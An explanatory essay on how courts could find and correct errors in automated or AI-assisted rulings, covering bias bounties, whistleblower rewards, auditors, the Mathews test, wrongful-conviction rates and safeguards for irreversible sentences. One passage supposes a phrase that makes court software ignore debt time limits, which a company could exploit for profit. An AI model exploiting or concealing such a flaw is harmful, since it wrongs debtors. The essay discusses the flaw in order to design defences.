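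In 2021, Twitter held the first contest that paid people to find bias in an algorithm. Entrants had a week to examine a program that cropped photographs, and five winners shared $7,000. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the best entry showed that the program favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. Other entrants found that it rarely focused on people with white hair and favoured English over Arabic script in memes.

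Some entries considered groups that Twitter's study had not covered, including veterans and people with disabilities. Courts have good reason to ask outsiders too, because their auditors also test only for the flaws they think of. But Twitter took little risk, because it had already published the code and begun to phase out the program. A court could similarly invite people to test its online forms while keeping its risk scores closed. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised Twitter's openness but said the contest fell far short of addressing the harm algorithms do.

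Twitter's method of scoring entries would be a poor model for finding rare flaws. It gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discourages people from looking for flaws that affect small groups, as Kucenko and colleagues explain. They also describe a mathematical scheme in which the payment can depend on the size of the affected group. A court that copied either method would pay least for the errors that random audits are most likely to miss.

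A contest may attract many entries and still reveal little. OpenAI's 2022 contest for feedback on ChatGPT drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. According to Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, one researcher thought the contest had revealed no new types of failure, mainly because of mistakes in how it was designed.

### Rewards for whistleblowers and lawyers

The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it. A successful whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The Justice Department announced more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments for the year to September 2025, and whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year.

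National Law Review's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* (2026) reports that whistleblower suits accounted for about $5.3 billion of the total, including $2.3 billion from cases the government had declined to join. Rewards can therefore lead private people to pursue cases that officials do not. The total is uncertain, though, because it includes judgments still on appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

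Rewarding insiders would suit some court errors, since staff in the English courts knew about hidden documents years before the public did. But the False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly cheat the government, so it wouldn't cover an honest programming mistake. Its rewards also come out of recovered money, and when a tribunal overlooks a claimant's medical report, there is usually no recovery to fund a reward for the employee who exposed the fault.

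Lawyers' success fees have a similar limit. A lawyer who takes a third of the winnings would earn €4 from a debtor who gets back €12. If all 400 overcharged debtors sued together, the fee would be €1,600, which would pay for only a few hours' work.

A court can make such cases more attractive by ordering the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs. This is fair when the losing side caused the problem, but a creditor who trusted the court's faulty program did nothing wrong, so the state should pay instead.

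### Staked challenges

In some online dispute systems, challengers risk their own money. UMA, a cryptocurrency project, settles disputes about the outcome of bets on the website Polymarket. Someone proposes an answer and deposits a stake, and the answer stands if nobody objects in time. Anyone who disagrees can deposit a matching stake. People who hold UMA's tokens then vote, and the winner gets their own stake back, plus part of the loser's.

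This discourages frivolous challenges, but people with enough tokens can sway the vote. In March 2025, voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not signed one. People had bet about $7 million on the question, and one holder reportedly cast around a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its guidance but refused refunds.

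A court could use refundable stakes, but it should not let people who stand to gain or lose money from the answer decide who is right.

### When is it worth reporting a flaw?

A person motivated by money will search for flaws only if the expected payment is greater than the cost of searching, c. The expected payment is p × a × B, where p is the chance that a search finds a flaw, a is the chance that the court accepts a genuine report, and B is the bounty.

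Suppose a court offers €2,000 for finding an error, a search costs €300 and has a 10% chance of success, and the court accepts 80% of genuine reports. These figures are invented. The expected payment is €160, so nobody motivated by money will search. A bounty of €5,000 would raise the expected payment to €400, which is enough. The court could instead provide a test copy that cuts the cost of a search to €100, and then €2,000 would be enough.

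Someone who has found a flaw gains financially from reporting it only if the bounty, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, exceeds the expected gain from exploiting or selling the flaw. The cost of searching no longer matters at that point. If a certain phrase makes the software ignore the time limit on old debts, a company with 500 expired claims of €1,000 each could win €500,000. Reporting the flaw for a €5,000 bounty, with an 80% chance of being paid, would bring in €4,000 on average.

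No court could sensibly offer a bounty larger than what that company could gain from the flaw. Even if the court had a 30% chance of catching the company and cancelling the judgments, the company would still gain €350,000 on average by exploiting the flaw, so the fine would have to exceed about €1.15 million to make reporting more attractive. Bounties are more useful for getting people who own no debts to find the flaw first. Those people might sell their discovery to the company, so the court would also need to punish such sales.

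Bounties can be very large when a thief could profit from a flaw. The cryptocurrency business Uniswap offered a bounty of up to $15.5 million in November 2024, according to Fortune's *bug bounties*.

In small claims, a bounty based on total harm would not pay for much searching for rare flaws. If three debtors a year lose €100 each, the total harm is €300 a year. A fixed minimum payment would help. For decisions about liberty, the court should base the bounty on the harm to each person, however few people the flaw affects.

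### Rules for a court bounty

An outside panel should decide whether an error report is correct, to avoid the conflict of interest that the veterans' board had. Using a commercial bounty platform might not remove that conflict. The Algorithmic Justice League, which studies harm from algorithms, found that platforms' business models tend to make them favour the organisations they work for.

The panel would do best with errors it could verify, such as an invented precedent, a missed time limit or a wrong sum. It could also accept proof that the software's answer changes when an irrelevant detail is changed. If it paid for every sentence somebody considered too harsh, it would become a second appeal court, but one that doesn't hear the parties.

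Payment per flaw is usually better than payment per case. At €50 a case, someone who discovered a faulty interest formula that overcharged 400 debtors could submit their cases one by one and collect €20,000, and would earn more the longer the court took to fix the code. A single payment for the flaw removes this incentive to delay reporting it. Payment per case makes sense for one-off mistakes. In either system, the people who wrote the software or drafted the ruling should not be able to claim, because they could profit from deliberate errors.

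The state or the supplier could fund the rewards. The Los Angeles court's contract for drafting software is worth $314,000, so setting aside 5% of it would provide about $15,700, similar to the prizes in existing bias bounties. Suppliers might raise their prices to cover this, but those whose software has fewer flaws could offer the court a better deal.

A careless panel would attract weak claims. In *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards*, Rasmusen (1995) argued that people bring meritless lawsuits when they expect courts to make mistakes. If the panel wrongly accepted 2% of false reports and paid €5,000 for each, a false report would be worth €100 on average, and a chatbot could write one for much less.

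Bug bounty platforms use several defences against weak claims. Under one rule, new researchers can submit only one report a day until they earn a reward. Under another, researchers pay a deposit, which they lose for spam but get back for honest mistakes. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) modelled the side effects of these rules mathematically in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. In their main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. When checking reports cost nothing, the company's total losses rose because attackers faced less competition to find the flaws. The stricter rules were worthwhile only when checking was expensive enough.

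A court would face the same trade-off, since a debt collection company looking for a loophole would not pay the deposit. The court could require a refundable deposit from people who submit many reports and waive it for anyone reporting an error in their own case.

A successful bounty claim should also lead to relief for the people the error harmed. Otherwise a stranger could collect €5,000 for proving that a debtor had overpaid, while the debtor got nothing back. Once the panel confirms a flaw, the court should look for every affected case and notify the parties, as English courts did after the Form E error. The court should correct simple sums automatically unless the other side objects. If a correction would leave someone else worse off, a judge should hear both sides first. Some results, such as an American acquittal, would have to stand.

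### What outsiders would need

Outsiders need decisions to examine, but many payment orders and default judgments never appear in a public database. Even public records can be expensive. The US federal courts' online system charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. Someone would need about 3,000 case files to have a good chance of seeing a flaw that affects 1 case in 1,000. Downloading just one document from each could cost as much as $9,000.

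Outsiders paid to find errors also need the court's logs, including any changes the judge made to the software's output. Without these, they can't tell whether the software or the judge caused a wrong ruling.

A test copy is probably the most useful form of access. Twitter released the code of its cropping program before its contest. A court could keep the copy on its own computers and let approved outsiders run invented cases through it without seeing the supplier's trade secrets. The tests would need limits to keep litigants from using them to look for flaws to exploit.

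Researchers would need legal protection too. A 2018 article in Vice pointed out that testing an algorithm often involves fake accounts or automated data collection, which can create legal trouble. Testing a live court system would be worse, since filing an invented claim could be a crime. The rules should therefore protect researchers who follow them and never require proof that would harm a real litigant. Oyama and colleagues describe bug report reviewers who refused to reward people for finding leaked security keys without a demonstration that would have amounted to an attack.

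### Privacy, judicial independence and the French ban

Court files contain medical reports, bank statements and details about children. Removing names may not protect people in the cases where rare flaws occur, because an unusual fact can identify someone. Courts could open the test copy to many people but restrict real files to vetted researchers with a duty of confidentiality.

France also passed a law in 2019 that bans reusing the identity of a judge or court clerk to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. France's Constitutional Council upheld the rule, explaining that profiles of judges could encourage litigants to choose courts strategically.

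A debt buyer could use such profiles to file its claims where judges reject the fewest, and a judge who knew that a company ranked her might change her rulings to improve her score. The profiles could also help people harass judges.

But the ban makes some bad practices harder to expose. An outsider could not lawfully use named decisions to show that one judge accepts every AI draft while her colleagues reject a tenth of them. Lawyers who appear before the same judges every week will notice their habits anyway, so the ban puts people without such a lawyer at a disadvantage.

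A court could give researchers a random code for each judge instead of a name. The researchers could then see that judge 17 had accepted 1,000 drafts in a row and report this to an independent body that knew who judge 17 was. The code would not hide a judge's identity in a court with only two or three judges, so small courts might have to combine their data. People should still be able to test the software, since an interest calculation doesn't depend on the judge's name.

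### Bounties or a public auditor?

A standing public auditor could demand records that courts would never give to strangers. It could also examine dull systems that attract no bounty hunters. By checking random samples, it could estimate how often a court makes mistakes. A bounty cannot provide that estimate, because ten reports could mean that the software has many flaws or that many people looked for them.

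The auditor's staff receive their salaries whether or not they find anything, so they can investigate even when they are unlikely to find an error. But they may share the court's assumptions, as Washington's prison staff shared the assumptions built into their software. Bounty hunters are more varied, and the court pays only those who find errors. They may still concentrate on flaws that are easy to find and ignore a system that affects few people.

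The auditor could also use software to choose cases. Laqueur and Copus, in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose models that predict how a court would normally decide and send unusual rulings for human review. This could identify a careless or biased judge without a bounty. It would work less well on a program that makes the same mistake every time, because the model might learn the mistake as the court's normal practice.

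A court that could afford either an auditor or a bounty, but not both, should choose the auditor, provided the auditor is independent and has the power to see records and publish its findings. If money allowed, a small bounty would be a useful addition. The auditor could run the bounty and verify the reports, and after an outsider proved that one debtor's order was wrong, the auditor could use the court's full records to find the other wrong orders.

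## What protects people when a sentence cannot be undone?

The best protection is a careful human decision before the sentence begins. After that decision, people depend on courts to postpone the sentence, preserve the evidence and accept late challenges. American courts generally postpone an execution while the prisoner appeals, but someone wrongly jailed for a weekend will usually be released before a higher court reviews the case.

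### What a court can give back

A wrong order to pay money is the easiest to reverse, because a court can order repayment with interest. An eviction is harder to reverse, because even if the tenant wins damages, the landlord may by then have let the flat to another family.

Someone who wins an appeal after deportation may be able to return, though not to the same job. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the US Supreme Court reasoned that deportation does not always cause irreparable harm, partly because people who win can come back. In 2012, the government admitted that it had overstated how much it helped them return.

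If a court wrongly takes a child away from her parents, it can send her home but cannot restore the months they spent apart. By then she may be attached to her foster parents, and a second move could do more harm. A court can release a prisoner early and order compensation, but it cannot return the time already served, and after an execution it can offer the person no remedy at all.

Even a short detention can be impossible to undo. If a judge wrongly holds a defendant for five days and an appeal takes three months, winning will not give him back those days or the job he lost. American courts sometimes decide such an appeal even after the detention has ended, if the same problem would otherwise keep recurring and escaping review, and the ruling may help later defendants.

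### The *Mathews* test

American courts often use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much checking a government decision needs. George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered, and his payments stopped. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

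The court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and work that those safeguards would involve.

Eldridge lost. The court considered medical reports fairly reliable, and he could respond to them in writing. He would also receive full back payments if he won later. The court contrasted him with welfare recipients, who may have nothing to live on while they wait. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

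Suppose a county lets software decide whether to hold people after arrest. The county makes 1,000 such detentions a year, which last a week on average, and 5% of them rest on a mistake that someone could verify, such as attributing another person's criminal record to the defendant. A defence lawyer asks for a 20-minute hearing before a judge within a day of each detention order. These figures are invented.

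The private interest is liberty, which back payments cannot restore. If the hearings catch 60% of the 50 mistakes, 30 people will each go home six days sooner, for a total of 180 fewer days in jail. The hearings take 333 hours and cost about $100,000 at $300 an hour. If a day in jail costs the county $150, it saves $27,000. The net cost is about $400 for each day of wrongful detention prevented, which is a strong case for the hearings.

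The *Mathews* test gives less help to victims of a rare flaw. The Supreme Court said that procedures should reflect the risk of error in cases generally, not in rare exceptions. If the software made only one mistake in 10,000 orders, the same hearings would look very expensive, though the person it wrongly jailed would lose just as much.

It is also disputed whether the test applies to criminal cases. In *Medina v. California* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to use it to judge a state's rules of criminal procedure. The court asks instead whether a rule offends a principle of justice so rooted in tradition and conscience that it ranks as fundamental. This standard favours the state when a defendant asks for a new kind of safeguard, such as access to software logs. It might favour a defendant who asks for a human judge, since human judging is deeply traditional.

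Bail falls between the two approaches because the defendant has not yet been convicted. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit applied *Mathews* to bail for minor offences in Harris County, Texas. It has since ruled that federal judges should generally leave such disputes to the state courts. *Mathews* is a useful checklist for anyone designing an automated system, even where it does not bind a court.

### How many errors become permanent?

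A simple model estimates how many people serve the whole of a wrong sentence:

irrecoverable errors = cases × error rate × share of errors not found before the sentence ends

The last term depends on how long the sentence lasts and how quickly somebody finds the error. If people find errors at a steady rate and take m days on average, the share of errors still undiscovered after a sentence of L days is e^(−L/m). The table applies this formula to a short detention and a long prison term, again using invented figures, with an error rate of 2% in both.

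| Sentence | Wrong decisions | Average time to find an error | Share not found in time | People who serve it all | Total time wrongly served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 200 of 10,000 | 60 days | 92% | 184 | 960 days |
| 5 days | 200 of 10,000 | 30 days | 85% | 169 | 921 days |
| 10 years | 20 of 1,000 | 10 years | 37% | 7 | 126 years |
| 10 years | 20 of 1,000 | 5 years | 14% | 3 | 86 years |

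Finding errors twice as fast saves long-term prisoners about 40 years of wrongful imprisonment. It saves people in short detention fewer than 40 days in total, because most are released before anyone reviews their cases. A hearing that prevented half of the wrongful short detentions would save about 480 days. Courts should therefore put most of their effort into the first decision when a sentence is short, and keep looking for errors when it is long.

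The count of irrecoverable errors also leaves out part of the damage. In the third row, 13 of the 20 prisoners leave early, but only after losing some of the ten years.

### How late the errors come to light

The best evidence on late discovery concerns convictions in human courts. Nobody has comparable figures for decisions made or assisted by software.

*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) studied 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them, or 1.6%, had been exonerated or had begun the proceedings that later cleared them. This share understates the rate of false conviction, because many of the others had arrived on death row only recently, and more than a third had left it for an ordinary prison term, after which lawyers and courts gave them much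 less attention. Prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one-eighth of the rate of those who did.

The researchers used survival analysis, a method from medicine for studies that some patients leave early. For each point after conviction, they calculated the chance of exoneration among people still under threat of execution. For example, if 1,000 people remain in the tenth year and two are cleared, the chance for that year is 0.2%. They combined these chances and estimated that 4.1% would be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat for 21.4 years (95% confidence interval, 2.8% to 5.2%).

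This method assumes that people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which is doubtful. Courts may be more willing to spare a prisoner whose guilt seems uncertain. The researchers therefore recalculated, assuming that nobody who was executed would have been cleared and that people moved to ordinary prison terms would have been cleared at twice the average rate. The result was 4.4%, so they consider 4.1% a cautious estimate. Some exonerated people may be guilty, but even if a tenth of them were, the estimate would be 3.7%.

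Gross and colleagues warn against applying their figure to other crimes. Paul Cassell, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that estimates above 1% greatly exaggerate the general problem. In *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate*, he puts the rate for violent crime at between 0.016% and 0.062%. He counts only people who did not commit the crime or whose supposed crime never happened, not those with a valid defence, such as self-defence, that the jury rejected.

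His method combines the error rate at trial, the share of cases that end in guilty pleas, and the ratio of wrongful convictions from trials to those from pleas. The result depends heavily on the figure for pleas. If 5% of convictions follow a trial and 1% of those are wrong, trials account for five wrongful convictions in every 10,000 convictions. If guilty pleas add only one more, the overall rate is 0.06%. But if 0.5% of guilty pleas come from innocent people, the overall rate is over 0.5%.

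Innocent people do plead guilty. Levy's *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (2026), quoting the National Registry of Exonerations, describes nearly 140 people in Harris County who were cleared of drug possession over four years. Many had pleaded guilty before a laboratory reported that the substances were not illegal drugs. These cases did not involve violent crimes, so they do not disprove Cassell's estimate, but they are a reason to doubt that a lack of exonerations means a lack of errors, since few people re-examine guilty pleas.

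Replying to a study of innocence claims in North Carolina, Cassell (2018) pointed out that the study also found a wrongful conviction rate far below 3% to 5%. The death penalty estimate and the lower ones may all be roughly right, since they cover different crimes and define innocence differently. None of them measures the error rate of sentencing software, which could be wrong about a guilty person's sentence.

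The harm to each wrongly convicted person is clearer than the rate of wrongful convictions. According to *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, the registry's main database covers 3,797 American exonerations since 1989. The people exonerated spent an average of 9.35 years in custody, or 35,457 years in total. MSUToday's *MSU professor's report reveals nearly 150 exonerations in 2024* (2025) reports that the 147 people exonerated that year had lost an average of 13.5 years each, and puts the states' liability at more than $4.6 billion.

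By April 2026 the registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, its lowest annual total since 2013. The low number doesn't show that courts are making fewer mistakes, because most of these convictions are old and the registry keeps finding cases it had missed. One of the 97 was Subramanyam Vedam, who had spent more than 40 years in prison. Pennsylvania juries convicted him of murder in 1983 and again in 1988, but his lawyers later found evidence that undermined a key witness and mistakes in the analysis of the victim's bullet wounds.

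Levy reports that immigration officers detained Vedam as soon as he was released, because an old deportation order still stood against him. An immigration appeal board cancelled the order in February 2026. Clearing someone of a crime does not automatically undo other decisions based on the conviction.

### Deadlines and finality

Finality is the rule that a decided case stays closed except on narrow grounds. It spares victims and witnesses repeated trials and lets courts spend their time on new cases. It also means that strong evidence of an error can arrive too late to reopen the case.

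American appeals usually concern procedural errors, and *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* notes that they rarely lead to exoneration. Most exonerations come afterwards, when new evidence appears, and by then the prisoner may have missed the deadline for presenting it. In federal cases, a defendant generally has three years after the verdict to request a new trial based on new evidence.

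The leading case on late evidence of innocence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Herrera v. Collins* (1993). Texas sentenced Leonel Herrera to death in 1982 for killing a police officer. Eight years later he produced sworn statements that his brother, who had since died, was the killer. *Is There a Constitutional Right to Demonstrate Actual Innocence* (1999), a US government explanation, points out that Texas allowed only 30 days for such evidence, so he had to take it to a federal court.

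The Supreme Court ruled against Herrera, holding that federal courts review state convictions for violations of the Constitution and do not correct mistakes of fact, so new evidence of innocence was not enough by itself. He could still ask for clemency, which the court called the traditional "fail safe". The evidence against him was strong. Two witnesses had identified him, including the dying officer, and he had carried a letter that implied he had killed another officer. Texas executed him that May.

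The court left open whether the Constitution would forbid executing someone who had truly persuasive proof of innocence and no state court to hear it, but said the standard would have to be extraordinarily high. *Chapter 7 Innocence*, a casebook chapter, says later decisions did not settle the question. In 2009 the court took the unusual step of ordering a hearing on new evidence for Troy Davis, whom Georgia had sentenced to death. The judge who held the hearing was not persuaded, and Georgia executed Davis in 2011.

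These rules would be even harder on someone who is guilty but received too long a sentence because of faulty software. Exceptions for innocence usually concern guilt rather than sentence length, so proof that a coding error had doubled a burglar's risk score might not qualify. If the law allowed late challenges only to convictions, he would have no remedy.

One of the Supreme Court's reasons for finality is weaker when the evidence comes from software. The Court worried that a second trial ten years later might be less reliable than the first, since memories fade and witnesses die. But if a court keeps the program and its input data, an expert can repeat the calculation then and get an equally reliable answer. Legislatures could therefore let people challenge a software error for as long as the sentence or its legal effects last.

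Longer deadlines would still not help people who have nobody to investigate their cases. *European exonerations* examined 144 cases and found that a formal case review body had contributed to only 12 of them. The rest depended mainly on the work of people involved in each case.

### Safeguards before the sentence begins

An automatic stay suspends an order as soon as someone appeals, without that person having to prove anything first. Federal judges must stay a death sentence during an appeal, but most prison sentences begin while the appeal is pending. To remain free, a federal defendant must show that she is unlikely to flee or endanger anyone, and that her appeal raises a substantial question likely to change the result. She can meet the second requirement by showing, for example, that the appeal would probably cut her sentence to less time than the appeal will take.

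Automatic stays would suit evictions that rest on an automated ruling, because the state can compensate a landlord for a few weeks' lost rent. They would suit bail poorly, because suspending every detention order would release people who had threatened witnesses. They are also hard to justify when enforcing or suspending an order could each do lasting harm. The order in *FJL v TGO*, a South African case about two children's private school, could have disrupted the children's education whether or not it took effect immediately.

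Mandatory de novo review by a human judge is a better safeguard for detention and long sentences. The judge should read the file and record a decision before seeing the software's answer. One Los Angeles judge, who spoke to CalMatters about the possible use of AI on post-conviction claims, feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis".

In the example of 1,000 ten-year sentences, spending an extra day of a judge's time on each would take about 8,000 hours. If that extra time prevented five of the 20 wrong sentences, it would save roughly 32 years of wrongful imprisonment. That seems well worth the salaries of about five judges.

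A ban on automated rulings above a set level of severity would be easier to enforce than a rule about how carefully judges must think. The ban should cover outcomes that a court could not fully reverse, including detention, deportation, eviction and the removal of a child. A limit based only on the size of a fine or debt would miss some serious cases, because a conviction for a minor offence can lead to deportation and an order to pay €500 can leave a tenant unable to pay the rent. Anyone facing such a consequence should be able to insist on a human judge.

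The ban would not cover AI-assisted rulings, such as the sentences that Malaysian magistrates signed after seeing a recommendation. For those, the court would still need the rule that the judge decides before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Supporters of automation could reply that a ban would cause wrongful detentions if software made fewer mistakes than judges. If judges wrongly detained 200 people a year and software would wrongly detain 50, the ban would cause 150 more wrongful detentions a year. A court could get much of the benefit by using the software only as a second check on detention orders, so that it could help free people but could not detain anyone. When the judge orders detention and the software recommends release, a second judge should review the case that day.

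### Safeguards after the sentence begins

Courts should keep the software's inputs, instructions, settings, output and exact version for at least as long as the sentence and its legal effects last. For a prisoner like Vedam, that would mean more than 40 years. Commercial suppliers retire language models much sooner, so court contracts should require them to deposit a working copy with an independent body. If a supplier refuses, the court should not use its model for long sentences. The files may contain medical or family information, so only people with a reason to investigate the case should have access.

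When anyone finds a flaw, the court should notify every affected person and provide a lawyer to those in custody. The deadline for a challenge should run from that notice, not from the original judgment. Staff should begin with people whose sentences are about to end, because someone with 20 days left could otherwise serve all of them while waiting behind a prisoner with 20 years left. When the same flaw affected everyone in a group in the same way, relief for the whole group, such as the Act that quashed the Horizon convictions, is faster than reviewing each case.

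A court can't notify people it can't identify. If its records show the final sentence but not which version of the software the judge used, staff may have to reopen thousands of files to find three affected people.

### When waiting does the harm

Extra safeguards take time, which people may spend in jail. Suppose software could immediately release 6,000 people a year who would otherwise wait 12 hours for a judge. Requiring a judge in every case would keep them in jail for a combined 3,000 days, more than three times the 960 days that people wrongly spent in short detention in the earlier example.

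Courts should treat release and detention differently. A county could let software approve the release of people charged with minor offences but require a prompt human decision before the county holds anyone for longer. The software might wrongly release someone who then hurts another person, and that harm can be permanent too. Cases involving violent charges or threats against a particular person should therefore go straight to a judge, with judges on duty at night and at weekends.

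The same problem arises when a review takes a long time. A parent who has wrongly lost custody of a child suffers every month until the review ends, and a prisoner whose sentence is too long may serve all of it before then. Courts can reduce this harm by setting themselves a deadline. If a court has not finished reviewing a prisoner's sentence by the date he would go free without the disputed part, it should release him until the review is finished, unless a judge finds specific evidence that he is dangerous.
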